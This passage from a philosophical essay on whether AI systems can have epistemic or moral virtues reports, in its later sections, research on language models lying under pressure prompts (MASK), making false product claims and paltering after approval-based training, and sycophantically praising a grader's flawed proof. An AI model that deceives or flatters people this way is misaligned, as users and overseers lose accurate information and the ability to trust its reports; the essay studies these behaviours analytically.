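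Nyrup and another critic, Song, think a trustworthy system also needs dispositions that foster social harmony, which moves the discussion from epistemic to moral virtue. Simion and Kelp could reply that a system might have a social function too, and fulfil it. Their account would then apply to a robot designed to treat others well just as it applies to a program designed to read scans, and neither kind of virtue would be easier to ascribe.

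## A lawyer who argues well without caring what is true

A reliabilist can credit a mammogram program with an epistemic virtue without asking whether it has desires, because her definition of virtue does not require any. Responsibilists think this leaves out the most important thing, which is caring about the truth. In *Veritic Desire*, Pritchard (2021) imagines a defence lawyer who wins her client's case by reasoning well but does not care whether anything she says is true, as long as her story sounds plausible. Pritchard grants that her performance is superb but denies that it displays intellectual virtue.

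Pritchard argues that people can use a cognitive skill for any purpose, whereas an intellectual virtue comes with a particular motivation. He calls it veritic desire, and it is the motivation for truth that responsibilists include in their definition of intellectual virtue. The lawyer values truth only as a means to winning. She will state a fact that helps her client and steer the jury away from one that doesn't. Pritchard sees nothing wrong with wanting some truths because they are useful, as when someone looks up the time of a train, but a person with intellectual virtue also values truth for its own sake.

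An AI system could be in much the same position. Suppose developers show a system's answers to human graders and then adjust the system to give more answers of the kind the graders rate highly. (Developers do train language models partly in this way.) After many rounds the system writes clear, well-organised answers, and most of them are true, because graders usually prefer true answers to false ones. But the training rewarded whatever the graders approved of, so if they had preferred a plausible falsehood, it would have pushed the system towards that instead.

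Ohlhorst similarly thought that the chat systems of a few years ago aimed at plausible language rather than accuracy, so they had at best a practical virtue, a skill in producing text. Current systems make far fewer mistakes, but that doesn't answer his objection, because a good lawyer can also avoid mistakes without caring what is true.

The lawyer is a slightly imperfect example for Pritchard because she has two separate failings. She doesn't value truth for its own sake, and in court she isn't even trying to say what is true. Sosa (2021), in *On Veritism. Pritchard's Defense*, mentions a prize show contestant, who aims at truth but values it as a means to winning. Someone who readily denies the lawyer an intellectual virtue may well hesitate to deny one to a contestant who has studied for years and is almost always right. Pritchard's condition excludes them both. The lawyer is therefore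 good evidence that intellectual virtue must aim at truth, but weaker evidence that it requires loving truth for its own sake.

Whether an AI system trained on approval resembles the lawyer or the contestant depends on how its graders judge answers. If they check every answer against a reliable key, the system, like the contestant, can win only by being right. If they go by how convincing an answer sounds, it can win approval with a persuasive answer that is false, as the lawyer can.

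### A motive and reliable success

Zagzebski (1996), in *Virtues of the Mind*, defines a virtue, whether moral or intellectual, as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" with two components. The motivation component is a lasting tendency to act from a motive that aims at a certain end, and the success component is reliability in bringing that end about. A benevolent person wants other people to do well and must also be reasonably good at helping them. An open-minded person wants the truth, and her willingness to consider other views must help her find it.

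Because of the success component, good intentions alone do not count as virtue. In *Responses*, a reply to critics, Zagzebski (2000) describes someone who acts from kindness but is so inept that he keeps hurting people's feelings. She says he lacks the virtue of kindness.

The lawyer lacks the motivation that intellectual virtue requires. Zagzebski thinks motivation matters more than effectiveness in defining a virtue, while effectiveness matters more in defining a skill. Nearly all the lawyer's abilities are on her list of intellectual skills, which includes verbal and logical abilities and a talent for thinking up counterexamples. Fairness in weighing other people's arguments is on her list of intellectual virtues. She adds that a virtue has an opposite, a vice, which people also acquire by habit, whereas the only candidate for the opposite of a skill is not having it.

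Other responsibilists put less weight on success. James Montmarquet, whose early work on the subject dates from 1987, takes the epistemic virtues to be roughly the traits that a person who wants the truth would want to have. Someone can have these traits and still be mostly wrong. Ptolemy wrongly put the earth at the centre of the universe, but it doesn't follow that he was a less careful or less open-minded inquirer than Newton. If an evil demon deceived a conscientious thinker about everything, she would lose her knowledge but keep her virtues.

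In *The Inquiring Mind* (2011), Jason Baehr argues that an intellectual virtue makes its owner a better person in an intellectual respect because it involves a positive attitude towards truth, knowledge and similar goods. As Ohlhorst reads him, such a trait must have a good motive but need not reliably achieve what that motive aims at.

These disagreements matter little for a machine that is usually right. It has the success that Zagzebski requires and Montmarquet and Baehr do not, but all three would still deny it virtue because it lacks a motive. On Baehr's account, even a machine with something like a motive would also have to be capable of personal worth, and few people think a program is.

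### If both kinds of virtue need motives

Responsibilists can now set out their reply to the asymmetry claim step by step.

1. A moral virtue such as kindness requires a good motive.
2. An epistemic virtue such as open-mindedness requires a motive too, namely a motivation for truth.
3. AI systems have no motives.
4. Therefore AI systems have neither moral nor epistemic virtues.

The argument is valid, but reliabilists will reject its second step. Someone who accepts that step can still think epistemic virtues are easier to *check*, because half of what Zagzebski requires is reliable success, and an examiner can score how often a program answers questions correctly. The argument denies that machines come closer to meeting the conditions for epistemic virtue than those for moral virtue.

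Once a machine has motives of some sort, it is less clear that it is equally far from having epistemic and moral virtues. A defender of the asymmetry claim might say that a motivation for truth is fairly simple, because it is a preference for accurate answers over inaccurate ones, whereas concern for other people requires understanding what is good for them. But responsibilists don't think that a motivation for truth is simple either.

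She might instead credit machines with skills rather than virtues. A system with no motives could still have the logical and verbal skills on Zagzebski's list, and perhaps people notice these skills when they call a machine a good reasoner. But Zagzebski also lists moral skills, such as knowing what to say to someone in mourning or how to give without embarrassing the recipient, and nothing in her account of skills rules out a program acquiring them. Anyone who grants machines the intellectual skills without the virtues should be willing to consider the moral skills on the same terms.

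Zagzebski rejects the asymmetry for a more radical reason. She argues that Aristotle's division between moral and intellectual virtues is unimportant, and that intellectual virtues are a subset of moral virtues. If so, nobody could consistently credit a machine with an intellectual virtue while denying that it has any moral virtue. One could still say that carefulness is easier for a machine than kindness, but both would be moral virtues.

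### Good coffee from an unreliable machine

In *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), Zagzebski asks why knowledge is better than a belief that merely happens to be true. Reliabilists say that knowledge comes from a reliable source. She replies that reliability has no value of its own. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good, while a tap that reliably drips is not good, because nobody wants dripping water. Since the machine's reliability gets its value from the espresso, it can't make the espresso better. Likewise, the reliability of a belief's source can't make a true belief better.

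Finding some other merit in the machine doesn't help. The espresso tastes the same even if the machine is working exactly as its designers intended, or deserves all the credit for the coffee. Zagzebski concludes that it is a mistake to treat a belief as the product of a believer, as espresso is the product of a machine. She proposes that knowing is related to the knower as an act is related to an agent. A motive can make an act better. If one person gives a friend a book out of affection and another gives the same book to put the friend in her debt, the first gift is the better act. In the same way, love of truth can make a true belief better than an equally true belief held out of vanity.

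This argument is often good against reliabilist theories of knowledge, but it is weaker against the idea of a virtuous machine. Zagzebski accepts that a reliable espresso machine is good but denies that its goodness improves the coffee. A defender of the asymmetry claim wants to say only that the machine has an excellence, which the argument allows, but it is the kind of excellence a tool has. According to Zagzebski, a trait can explain the value of knowledge only if it is good for some reason beyond the true beliefs it produces, and a program whose only merit is its accuracy has no such trait.

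Sosa replies that the objection succeeds only against process reliabilism, which treats a belief as separable from whatever produced it. A map is separable in this way, since one that shows the right road to Larissa guides a traveller just as well if the cartographer was guessing. But Sosa thinks a belief is an attempt to get something right, so it should be compared with the barista's performance, not with the coffee. He holds that for attempts of every kind, success is better than failure, competence is better than incompetence, and success through competence is better than success by luck. A belief that is true because the believer was competent is therefore better than a lucky guess that is also true.

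An attempt can be excellent without a good motive. Sosa's example is Lee Harvey Oswald, whose shot at President Kennedy was excellent as a shot but deplorable as an act. A reliabilist can therefore say that the lawyer's reasoning is excellent as an attempt to persuade, and the contestant's answers as attempts to reach the truth, without asking what either of them cares about.

Sosa's answer depends on agency, which is a problem for the asymmetry claim, because part of the appeal of epistemic virtues for machines was that they seemed not to require an agent. He says that virtue reliabilism avoids the objection because it focuses on agents and their attempts, not on processes. If a mammogram program merely runs a process, Zagzebski's objection applies to its risk scores as it does to cups of espresso. One could reply that the program makes attempts in a thin sense, as a heart does when it pumps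 blood. But in that sense an espresso machine also attempts to make espresso, and it becomes hard to say why Sosa's answer covers the program and not the machine.

### What the motive has to be like

If epistemic virtue does require a motivation for truth, whether an AI can have it depends on what that motivation involves. Pritchard says that veritic desire, the desire for truth, need not involve any particular mental state at a given moment or any explicit pursuit of a goal. It shapes what a person believes, asserts and doubts from day to day, often without her reflecting on it. People acquire it through habituation and by imitating others who value truth.

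If Pritchard is right, a person could still be motivated by truth if nothing went through their mind when they answered a question, or if they treated truth as important only because someone had trained them to. These two familiar reasons for denying motives to machines are therefore weaker than they seem. But Pritchard also describes veritic desire as a deep aspiration to get things right and to avoid deceit, including self-deceit, and says that virtuous people value truth because they recognise that it is valuable. A system would also need something that played these roles.

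The object of this desire is also harder to specify than it first appears. Sosa (2001), in *For the love of truth*, imagines a patient in a dentist's waiting room with nothing to read except the telephone book. If she wanted truth as such, she would be passing up a great many truths by dozing off. Nobody wants the truths about the positions of sand grains in the Sahara either. Pritchard agrees that love of truth can't mean wanting as many true beliefs as possible, since one could then satisfy it by memorising café menus. He answers that someone who has learned to love truth properly will, *because* of that love, prefer a weighty truth to a trivial one. On his view, she wants to understand the fundamental nature of reality, so her preference doesn't depend on a separate interest in importance.

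This makes it harder to tell from a test whether a system is motivated by truth. A benchmark usually gives one point for each correct answer, whether the question is about cosmology or a menu. The examiner also chooses the questions, so the test doesn't show which questions the system would have pursued. Pritchard even doubts that a person's beliefs can be counted, because it is unclear whether someone looking at a coffee shop's sign has one belief about it or separate beliefs about its colour, shape and distance. A fixed list of questions avoids that problem, but only by leaving out the choice of what to inquire into.

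Zagzebski's account of motives is more demanding. In *Virtues of the Mind*, a motive is an emotion that initiates and directs action, and in her 2003 article she counts love of truth among such motives. Taken strictly, her account contradicts the premise that epistemic virtue requires no feeling, and no machine without emotions could have epistemic virtue.

However, Zagzebski thinks one can have an emotion without feeling it, so a machine would not need to feel its love of truth whenever it acted on that love. When the philosopher William Alston objected that emotion plays no part in her theory of knowledge, she agreed that the theory's structure does not require motives to be emotions and said she did not insist that they are. She still expected emotion to play the same role in thinking as in conduct.

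Zagzebski concedes that the centrality of emotion matters more to her theory as a theory of ethics than as a theory of knowledge. This concession is the best support for the asymmetry claim from a responsibilist. One could then hold that kindness requires emotion, while open-mindedness requires only a lasting state that directs inquiry towards truth. A machine might have such a state without emotion. Whether any machine does is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to collect evidence on it from inside language models. Zagzebski would not welcome this argument, since she hoped that further work would bring emotion back into epistemology, but it allows a responsibilist to accept the asymmetry claim without becoming a reliabilist.

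### Motives without self-awareness

The asymmetry argument also relied on externalism. People often associate externalism with reliabilism and take responsibilism to be a form of internalism. Brogaard, in *Virtue Epistemology and Epistemic Responsibility* (2023), points out that responsibilists need not be internalists. Code and Montmarquet had internalist sympathies, but Zagzebski does not require a knower to be able to find out by introspection what connects her belief with its ground. Brogaard therefore classifies Zagzebski's theory as externalist.

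If that is right, a machine would need the motive itself to pass Zagzebski's test, though it would not need to be able to report that motive. The premise about awareness still holds, but it no longer favours epistemic virtue, because Zagzebski applies the same definition of virtue to kindness and open-mindedness. If the definition does not require an open-minded person to be able to identify her own motives, it does not require this of a kind person either. Aristotelians who say that a morally virtuous agent must choose her acts knowingly need a further argument to show that moral virtue is different.

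One of Zagzebski's own examples fits awkwardly with Brogaard's classification. Greco had asked about a mathematical genius who reaches the truth reliably without performing any acts of intellectual virtue. Zagzebski suspected that such a person would turn out to have unusual virtues. But she added that if the genius could say nothing at all about how she reached her answers, she would not have knowledge, because "machine-like reliability" is not enough. Zagzebski seems to require at least some access to one's own thinking. This requirement concerns knowledge rather than virtue, so it does not directly contradict the classification, but an opaque program would be in the same position as a genius who could not explain her answers.

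Zagzebski also limits her theory to human knowledge, whereas Greco wanted a definition that would cover non-human knowers too. She allows that another intelligent species might have different virtues, so her theory can show what a machine lacks compared with a virtuous person, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could have intellectual virtues of its own.

Brogaard then argues that reliabilists, too, must appeal to motives, focusing on Sosa's view that knowledge comes in grades. Above the lowest grade, animal knowledge, Sosa places "knowing full well", which also requires the believer to judge competently whether she is in a position to get the answer right. At dusk, for example, she may safely judge that a car is passing, but she should withhold judgement on whether it is black or dark blue. Brogaard thinks Sosa has to accept that this grade requires a motivation for truth. If she is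 right, machines without motives can have only animal knowledge on a reliabilist account. That would still be enough for a modest version of the asymmetry claim, and a mammogram program would be a good candidate for animal knowledge.

### A reason to act and a habit of checking

Van Eyghen proposes that algorithms can meet the motivation condition if a motivation is only a reason to act in a certain way. If it is a mental state, he says, computers do not have one at present. On the first reading, algorithms can have a motivation for truth because people programmed them to seek it. He also gives a more technical reason, which is that training adjusts many algorithms to reduce a cost function, a number that measures how far their answers are from the correct ones.

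His proposal conflates two things that people call reasons. A clock strikes twelve because a clockmaker built it to, which explains what the clock does but is not a consideration that the clock acts on. Being programmed to seek truth is a reason of this kind, and if it counted as a motivation, every tool, including a knife, would be motivated to perform its function. A state inside the system that favours accurate answers, and continues to do so in unfamiliar situations, would be more like a motive. Training might produce such a state, but the existence of a cost function does not show that it has.

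A cost function measures how far a program's output is from the labels in its training data, not how far it is from the truth. If radiologists have labelled a set of images wrongly, the program's cost will fall as it learns their mistakes. By Van Eyghen's standard, a program trained on approval has approval as its reason, so his proposal is at least right about the system that resembles the lawyer.

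Van Eyghen's argument is stronger when he turns to particular virtues. He suggests that an algorithm behaves in an open-minded way if it takes several sources of information into account, and notes that engineers have procedures that penalise an algorithm for being too certain or settling on a solution too quickly. These procedures do part of what open-mindedness does for a person, and on a functional account that may be enough for a limited form of the virtue. A responsibilist will object that the lawyer also considers every source of information when it suits her case, and that this doesn't make her open-minded.

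Sosa offers reliabilists another way to accommodate character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness, which he counts as auxiliary competences. In Ohlhorst's illustration, curiosity leads someone to climb a mountain, and from the top her eyesight gives her true beliefs about things she could not see before. ChatGPT's Wikipedia plugin plays a similar role. Ohlhorst says that it gives the system a kind of habit, which improves its reliability, but that it has nothing to do with responsibilist agency.

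Pritchard, making a different point, describes a chef who tastes her food to find out whether she has achieved her goal of making it delicious. When the plugin compares an answer with Wikipedia, it performs a similar check, but only the engineers have the goal of getting the answer right. They could remove the plugin to make the system faster, and nothing in the system would be a reason not to.

An auxiliary virtue may not require caring what is true. Suppose the lawyer checks every fact in her speech because she knows that the prosecutor will do the same. Checking makes her more reliable about those facts, so on Sosa's account it seems to qualify as an auxiliary competence, though Pritchard would call it a skill. A defender of the asymmetry claim who sides with Sosa here has to allow a moral counterpart. A habit of asking people what they need makes a helper better able to help them, and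 a machine could have that habit as easily as a habit of checking Wikipedia.

### The hundredth question

A hypothetical example shows how much the motive matters in practice. Suppose developers train system A on graders' approval and system K on an answer key checked by experts. A grader then asks both systems the same hundred questions. On 99 of them, both give the same true answers, and the grader approves. The last question is whether a proof the grader wrote is sound. The proof has a gap, which system K points out, while system A praises the proof.

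System A now has 99 true answers and the grader's approval for all 100, while System K has 100 true answers and approval for 99. An examiner who relies on the grader's ratings will prefer A. One who counts true answers will find K ahead by a single question, which might well be chance. Responsibilists will say the systems differed all along. System A got its 99 true answers because the grader was right about them, much as the lawyer tells the truth when it helps her client.

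A reliabilist can also see the difference if she looks beyond these hundred questions. Suppose that A always gives the answer its grader already believes and, to make the comparison harder, that K is a little less able than it first appeared and gets 4 questions in every 100 wrong, whoever is grading.

| Grader's own mistakes per 100 questions | True answers from A | True answers from K |
|---|---|---|
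| 1 | 99 | 96 |
| 4 | 96 | 96 |
| 30 | 70 | 96 |

System A is exactly as reliable as its grader. It does better than K when the grader is an expert and much worse when the grader is poorly informed. If a reliabilist takes expert graders as the normal conditions, she has to call A the better system, and here the responsibilist verdict seems more sensible. If she considers a wide range of graders, she can say, without any claim about motives, that A is competent at guessing opinions and K is competent at the subject.

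A could have gone wrong about the proof in two ways. Perhaps training on approval has spoiled its judgement, so that it no longer distinguishes a sound proof from one that its grader likes. It would then have lost a reliabilist virtue. Or perhaps some part of the system registers the gap, and the system praises the proof anyway. Its judgement would then be intact, and its fault would be closer to dishonesty, which most people regard as a moral failing. Pritchard's lawyer is a case of this second kind, since she may know that her client is guilty. Some of what seems wrong with her may therefore be a lack of moral virtue, which would make her a less useful example of a purely intellectual failing. Researchers can investigate such cases by pressing a language model to give up a correct answer and examining how it responds.

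System K's success on the hundredth question doesn't establish that it is motivated by truth. Training tied K to the answer key as it tied A to the graders, so K would have learned any errors in the key. Sosa imagines Big Brother brainwashing people into believing everything in an encyclopaedia. He thinks this would not be an unmixed epistemic good even if every entry were true. A system that had only memorised its key would be in a similar state to those people.

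A student who trusts her textbook also depends on its being right. But if she cares about the truth, she will look for other evidence when the book contradicts what she observes, even if the examiner marks by the book. Zagzebski says that a person with a virtuous motivation wants to find out the relevant facts and develop the skills that her end requires. Developers could test a system for this behaviour by giving it evidence against its own answer key when checking takes extra effort and brings no reward. Passing would be evidence of a state that functions in some ways like a motivation for truth. Critics would dispute whether that state was a motive, as they would if a robot kept helping people after its developers stopped rewarding it for doing so.

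## Language models that contradict their own answers under pressure

Counting a model's correct answers can't show whether a model that praises its grader's flawed proof can still recognise the flaw. Researchers get better evidence by asking a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once in a situation that favours a false answer.

### Accuracy and honesty as separate scores

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a large test on this plan. They call a model accurate if its beliefs match the facts, and honest if its statements match its beliefs. A model that sincerely repeats a common mistake is inaccurate but honest, while one that has the right answer but gives a different one is accurate but dishonest. They complain that developers often treat tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, which makes more knowledgeable models seem more honest.

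The test has 1,500 examples. Each contains a proposition (such as a figure for the US poverty rate in 2020), its true value (11.4 per cent), neutral questions about it, and a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to state something false. Here, the prompt might cast the model as press officer to a politician who has boasted of a lower figure.

The researchers give the model the pressure prompt and record its statement. They also ask the neutral question three times and, if the answer is a yes or a no, add two indirect questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the researchers record that it has no belief. A separate language model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims. A statement that differs from the belief counts as a lie. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand,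 their verdicts matched the automatic ones in 86.4 per cent of cases.

"Belief" here is defined functionally, as an answer that stays the same across related questions. A mammogram program has nothing this rich. Ren and colleagues point out that a model that gives Paris as the capital of France will also send a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. Critics can still doubt that such consistency is belief in the human sense, but without something like it the word "lie" would not apply.

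Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models of early 2025. These five are a selection from their results, in percentages of all examples.

| Model | Accurate | Lied under pressure | Stated its belief under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 26.6 | 47.6 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 63.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 28.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 40.6 | 26.7 | 28.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.1 | 13.9 |

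In these comparisons, a model's accuracy did not predict its honesty. Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 70B lied equally often, although one was twice as accurate as the other.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training, with a rank correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly). The honesty score, the share of examples without a lie, fell as computation increased, with a correlation of −0.60.

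That second figure is less alarming than it looks, because a model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition, so ignorance improves its score. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in the table, has the lowest lie rate because in almost three quarters of the examples it either evaded the question or had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples without a belief, the negative correlation weakened. In an Alignment Forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers write that they are confident that scale does not make models more honest, but not that it makes them less honest.

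Evasive answers raise a similar difficulty. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *The MASK Benchmark*, a reader suggested that evasion is neither obviously honest nor obviously dishonest. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should count as never lying. That is fair for a test of lying, but we would hardly call a witness honest if she refuses to answer any questions. Anyone testing for honesty therefore has to decide first how to count evasion.

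### What developers report

Several developers now publish results from this test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (its published testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model an honesty rate of 95.4 per cent on MASK, against 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If Anthropic scores the test as Ren and colleagues did, the comparable rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 was 73.4 per cent. Models have evidently become much better at this test, so the finding about scale does not mean that developers cannot make models more honest. Ren and colleagues attributed high scores to design decisions and fine-tuning.

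xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) supports that explanation. The company reports that training the model to be honest reduced its rate of lying. xAI had earlier released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent. A critic noted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that this exceeded the company's own limit of 50 per cent, and xAI argued that the result was no serious concern for a model meant for programming.

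The developers made these measurements themselves, and measurements can be wrong. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 includes a correction to its MASK result, made five days after the original. Scores also depend on the test, because a model can resist an incentive to state a falsehood and still fail to correct a user who has already stated one. Claude Mythos Preview did very well on MASK but rejected false premises in users' questions only 80.0 per cent of the time. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 did so 77.2 per cent of the time, and that Anthropic's expert testers found the model prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback".

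### An index of indifference

A model can also mislead without contradicting itself. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas Frankfurt's bullshitter, like Pritchard's defence lawyer, uses the truth only when it happens to help.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure this idea in *Machine Bullshit*. They put a statement to a model as a multiple-choice question and record the probability it assigns to the statement being true, then record whether the model asserts the statement when talking to a user. The Bullshit Index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the probabilities and the assertions. It is near 0 when assertions depend closely on the model's internal confidence and near 1 when they hardly depend on it.

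In an invented example, a model gives five statements a probability of 0.9 and five others a probability of 0.1.

| What the model asserts | Correlation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All five likely statements, no unlikely ones | 1 | 0 |
| All five likely statements, three unlikely ones | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four likely statements, four unlikely ones | 0 | 1 |
| No likely statements, all five unlikely ones | −1 | 0 |

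The systematic liar in the last row gets the same index as the sincere speaker in the first. This fits Frankfurt's account, since neither is indifferent to the truth, but it means that a low index does not show that a speaker is honest. Liang and colleagues use the sign of the correlation to tell the two apart. A model that asserted all ten statements would have no index, because a correlation needs some variation in what the model asserts.

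The researchers used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's approval. In their simulated shop, a customer sees only the prices of three products, while an AI assistant has information about their features. The customer asks for a particular feature. The cheapest product has the feature in some scenarios and lacks it in others, and in the rest the assistant has no information either way. The researchers tested two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

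After the training, the share of scenarios in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature when the product lacked it rose from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent. Where the assistant had no information, the rate rose from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent. The index rose by 0.285 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Meanwhile, the proportion of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating climbed above 80 per cent.

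Liang and colleagues conclude that the models had not become much more confused about the truth. The probabilities they assigned still reflected the information in front of them, but their claims reflected it far less closely. Ren and colleagues found something similar when they followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure and asked, in effect, whether it had been truthful. Its replies matched the test's result in 83.6 per cent of cases. Both results suggest that a model that praises a flawed proof may well still judge the proof correctly but fail to state that judgement.

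The shop experiment also covers paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A salesman palters, for instance, when he praises an investment fund's past returns and omits its risks. MASK excludes this by design because it covers only explicit falsehoods. Paltering became more common after the training, and its estimated harm to customers' choices nearly doubled. A developer who trained a model never to contradict its own beliefs could still end up with one that misled people by choosing which truths to tell, as the defence lawyer does.

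These figures may not generalise to every model trained on approval, because the two models were small and the shop offered an unusually direct reward for pleasing people. On two broader sets of questions, the four misleading habits the researchers tracked increased by roughly 4 to 10 per cent, much less than in the shop.

### The appearance of knowledge

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, offers a general explanation. People who rate answers tend to prefer fluent, complete and confident ones, and to mark down answers that admit ignorance. Training on these ratings therefore rewards the appearance of knowledge. The resulting system is polite, and when it lacks the information to answer, it makes something up in a helpful tone. DeVilling attributes this indifference to truth to the structure of the reward, and insists that it is not deception in the ordinary sense because the system needs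 no intention to mislead.

The best part of the essay is its distinction between calibration and humility. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, so one that is 70 per cent confident about each of 50 answers and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated. But if it presents all 50 as plain fact, its users cannot tell which answers to check, and those who trust it will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. On DeVilling's view, intellectual humility requires a speaker to assert no more than the evidence warrants. An examiner who looked only at the model's internal probabilities would give it full marks, even though it never told users how uncertain it was.

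DeVilling presents no new data and overstates the case by claiming that truth plays no part in the reward. The reward depends on truth as far as graders can recognise it, so the argument applies best where they cannot check whether an answer is true. The argument is also about what developers reward, since DeVilling proposes that they keep rating answers but give credit for well-placed uncertainty.

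Still, the pattern he describes has not disappeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. It also made up factual claims slightly more often than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. Both can happen when a model declines fewer questions, because it can then give more right answers and more wrong ones. These results do not show that training on approval caused the behavior.

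### Ninety right answers or five contradictions

Suppose model M answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly when an examiner asks neutrally, and model N answers 60 correctly. Under pressure, M contradicts its own answer on 30 questions and N on 5. The pressure in such tests pushes models towards false answers, so suppose every contradiction replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

| Per 100 questions | Model M | Model N |
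|---|---|---|
| True answers when asked neutrally | 90 | 60 |
| True answers under pressure | 60 | 55 |
| Honest mistakes under pressure | 10 | 40 |
| Contradictions of its own answer | 30 | 5 |

Under pressure, models M and N give nearly the same number of false answers, 40 and 45, but most of M's are lies and most of N's are honest mistakes.

A reliabilist will prefer M. M is ahead by 30 answers if the relevant ability is forming true beliefs, and its lies don't matter because it still has the right answer when it states the wrong one. M's lead under pressure shrinks to 5 if the ability is giving *other people* true beliefs, and it would fall behind N if it contradicted itself on 36 questions instead of 30. The reliabilist also has to say whether pressure is part of normal conditions, which is the generality problem again, though it probably is for a model that businesses use to sell things.

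Neither model will satisfy responsibilists. M has the reliable success that Zagzebski requires, but it gives up the truth on 30 questions for the sake of something else. N is steadier but has little success, since a coin would get about 50 of these questions right. Montmarquet and Baehr, who do not require success, could place N closer to virtue if its steadiness came from caring about the truth, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

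An outcome account judges a model's habits by their effects on the people who use it. N's habit of standing by its answers passes 40 mistakes on to its users, so the good that honesty does depends partly on how much the honest speaker knows. If every false answer did the same harm, M would be slightly better even under pressure. But M gives false answers where someone gains from them, and these may do more damage than mistakes scattered at random. On the other hand, users can recover M's knowledge by asking again in neutral terms, but rephrasing a question can't supply knowledge that N lacks. The verdict depends on how one weighs these effects, and the same problem arises when examiners score moral answers.

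So N comes out clearly ahead only if honesty counts for itself, apart from the truths it delivers.

### What pressure reveals about motives

M's contradictions are evidence that something in the model outweighs giving its own answer, but they don't prove that it lacks a motivation for truth. A spy may care deeply about finding out the truth and still lie to everyone she meets. Pritchard would probably not consider her intellectually virtuous, since he describes the desire for truth as including an aversion to deceit. But someone who thinks of intellectual virtue as excellence in inquiry could call her an excellent inquirer and a dishonest person.

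How a model interprets the prompt also matters, because lying requires intending the hearer to believe the falsehood. Ren and colleagues built that intention into their scenarios instead of checking for it in each response. They excluded obvious fiction and silly requests, but a model that drafts a false press statement may still be closer to an actor reading a part than to a liar, and the score does not distinguish the two.

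N's steadiness is even weaker evidence of a good motive. A registry clerk may read out exactly what is in the file, whoever is asking and whatever they offer him, without caring whether the file is correct. He would do extremely well on a test that compared his statements with his file. The honesty score in MASK doesn't use the true answer either. A system that settled its beliefs on 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, and always stated those beliefs, would be perfectly honest by this measure and right about half the time. A system can therefore have a robust habit of stating what its own answers support without valuing truth.

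Gains from training don't settle the matter either. When xAI trains a model to be honest and its lie rate falls, the model may have acquired something like a concern for honesty, or a habit of repeating under pressure the answer it would have given without it. When Ren and colleagues began their prompts with an instruction to be honest and truthful, the honesty scores of two small Llama models rose by 12.2 and 8.8 per cent. A person who told the truth only after such a reminder would seem more obedient than truthful.

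Repetition gives somewhat better evidence, because a virtue is a stable disposition. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6 to 42.1 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 44.5 to 63.0. On many questions where a model had seemed honest, it lied when the prompt was repeated. Repetition is a good test of stability, but the clerk would pass it too.

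Ren and colleagues also tried to find out why models lie. They had models choose between described outcomes, including honest acts such as returning a lost wallet and dishonest ones such as falsifying a financial report. Models that placed a higher value on the honest outcomes lied less on the main test. This is some evidence of a general preference that shows up in both stated choices and behaviour. But a model could prefer honest dealing without any interest in finding out what is true.

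### Honesty belongs to both kinds

Ren and colleagues call honesty a moral virtue, whereas *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* counts truthfulness as an epistemic one. That paper takes a broadly reliabilist view, on which AI systems do not need to understand truth as long as they track it reliably. But it requires epistemically virtuous behaviour as well as competence, so even on this view people want more from a source of knowledge than correct answers.

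The usual definitions do not specify whose true beliefs an epistemic virtue has to serve, so they leave open whether honesty is one. Honesty does little to improve the speaker's own beliefs, but it does a great deal for her listeners', which is also a way of treating them well. This overlap makes it harder to compare epistemic and moral virtues as separate kinds.

If honesty is a moral virtue, MASK is a counterexample to the premise that no examiner can measure a moral virtue with a score. Honesty is in one respect easier to check than accuracy, because an examiner can compare a model's statements with its beliefs using only the model's own answers, whereas to measure accuracy she needs to know the truth about every question. Someone who thinks epistemic virtues are easier to ascribe can reply that the test measures a habit of not contradicting oneself, and that real honesty also requires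 a good motive and a refusal to mislead by telling only some of the truth. That is reasonable, but epistemic virtue then has to meet the same standard, and an examiner can't learn any more about a model's motives by counting its correct answers than by counting its lies.

The results on scale would help her, however. Larger models were more accurate, but models did not become honest without deliberate training. These results seem to show that machines acquire an epistemic excellence more easily than a moral one. But if honesty is an epistemic virtue, the results show a difference among epistemic virtues, and one of the most important of them is not easy for machines to acquire.

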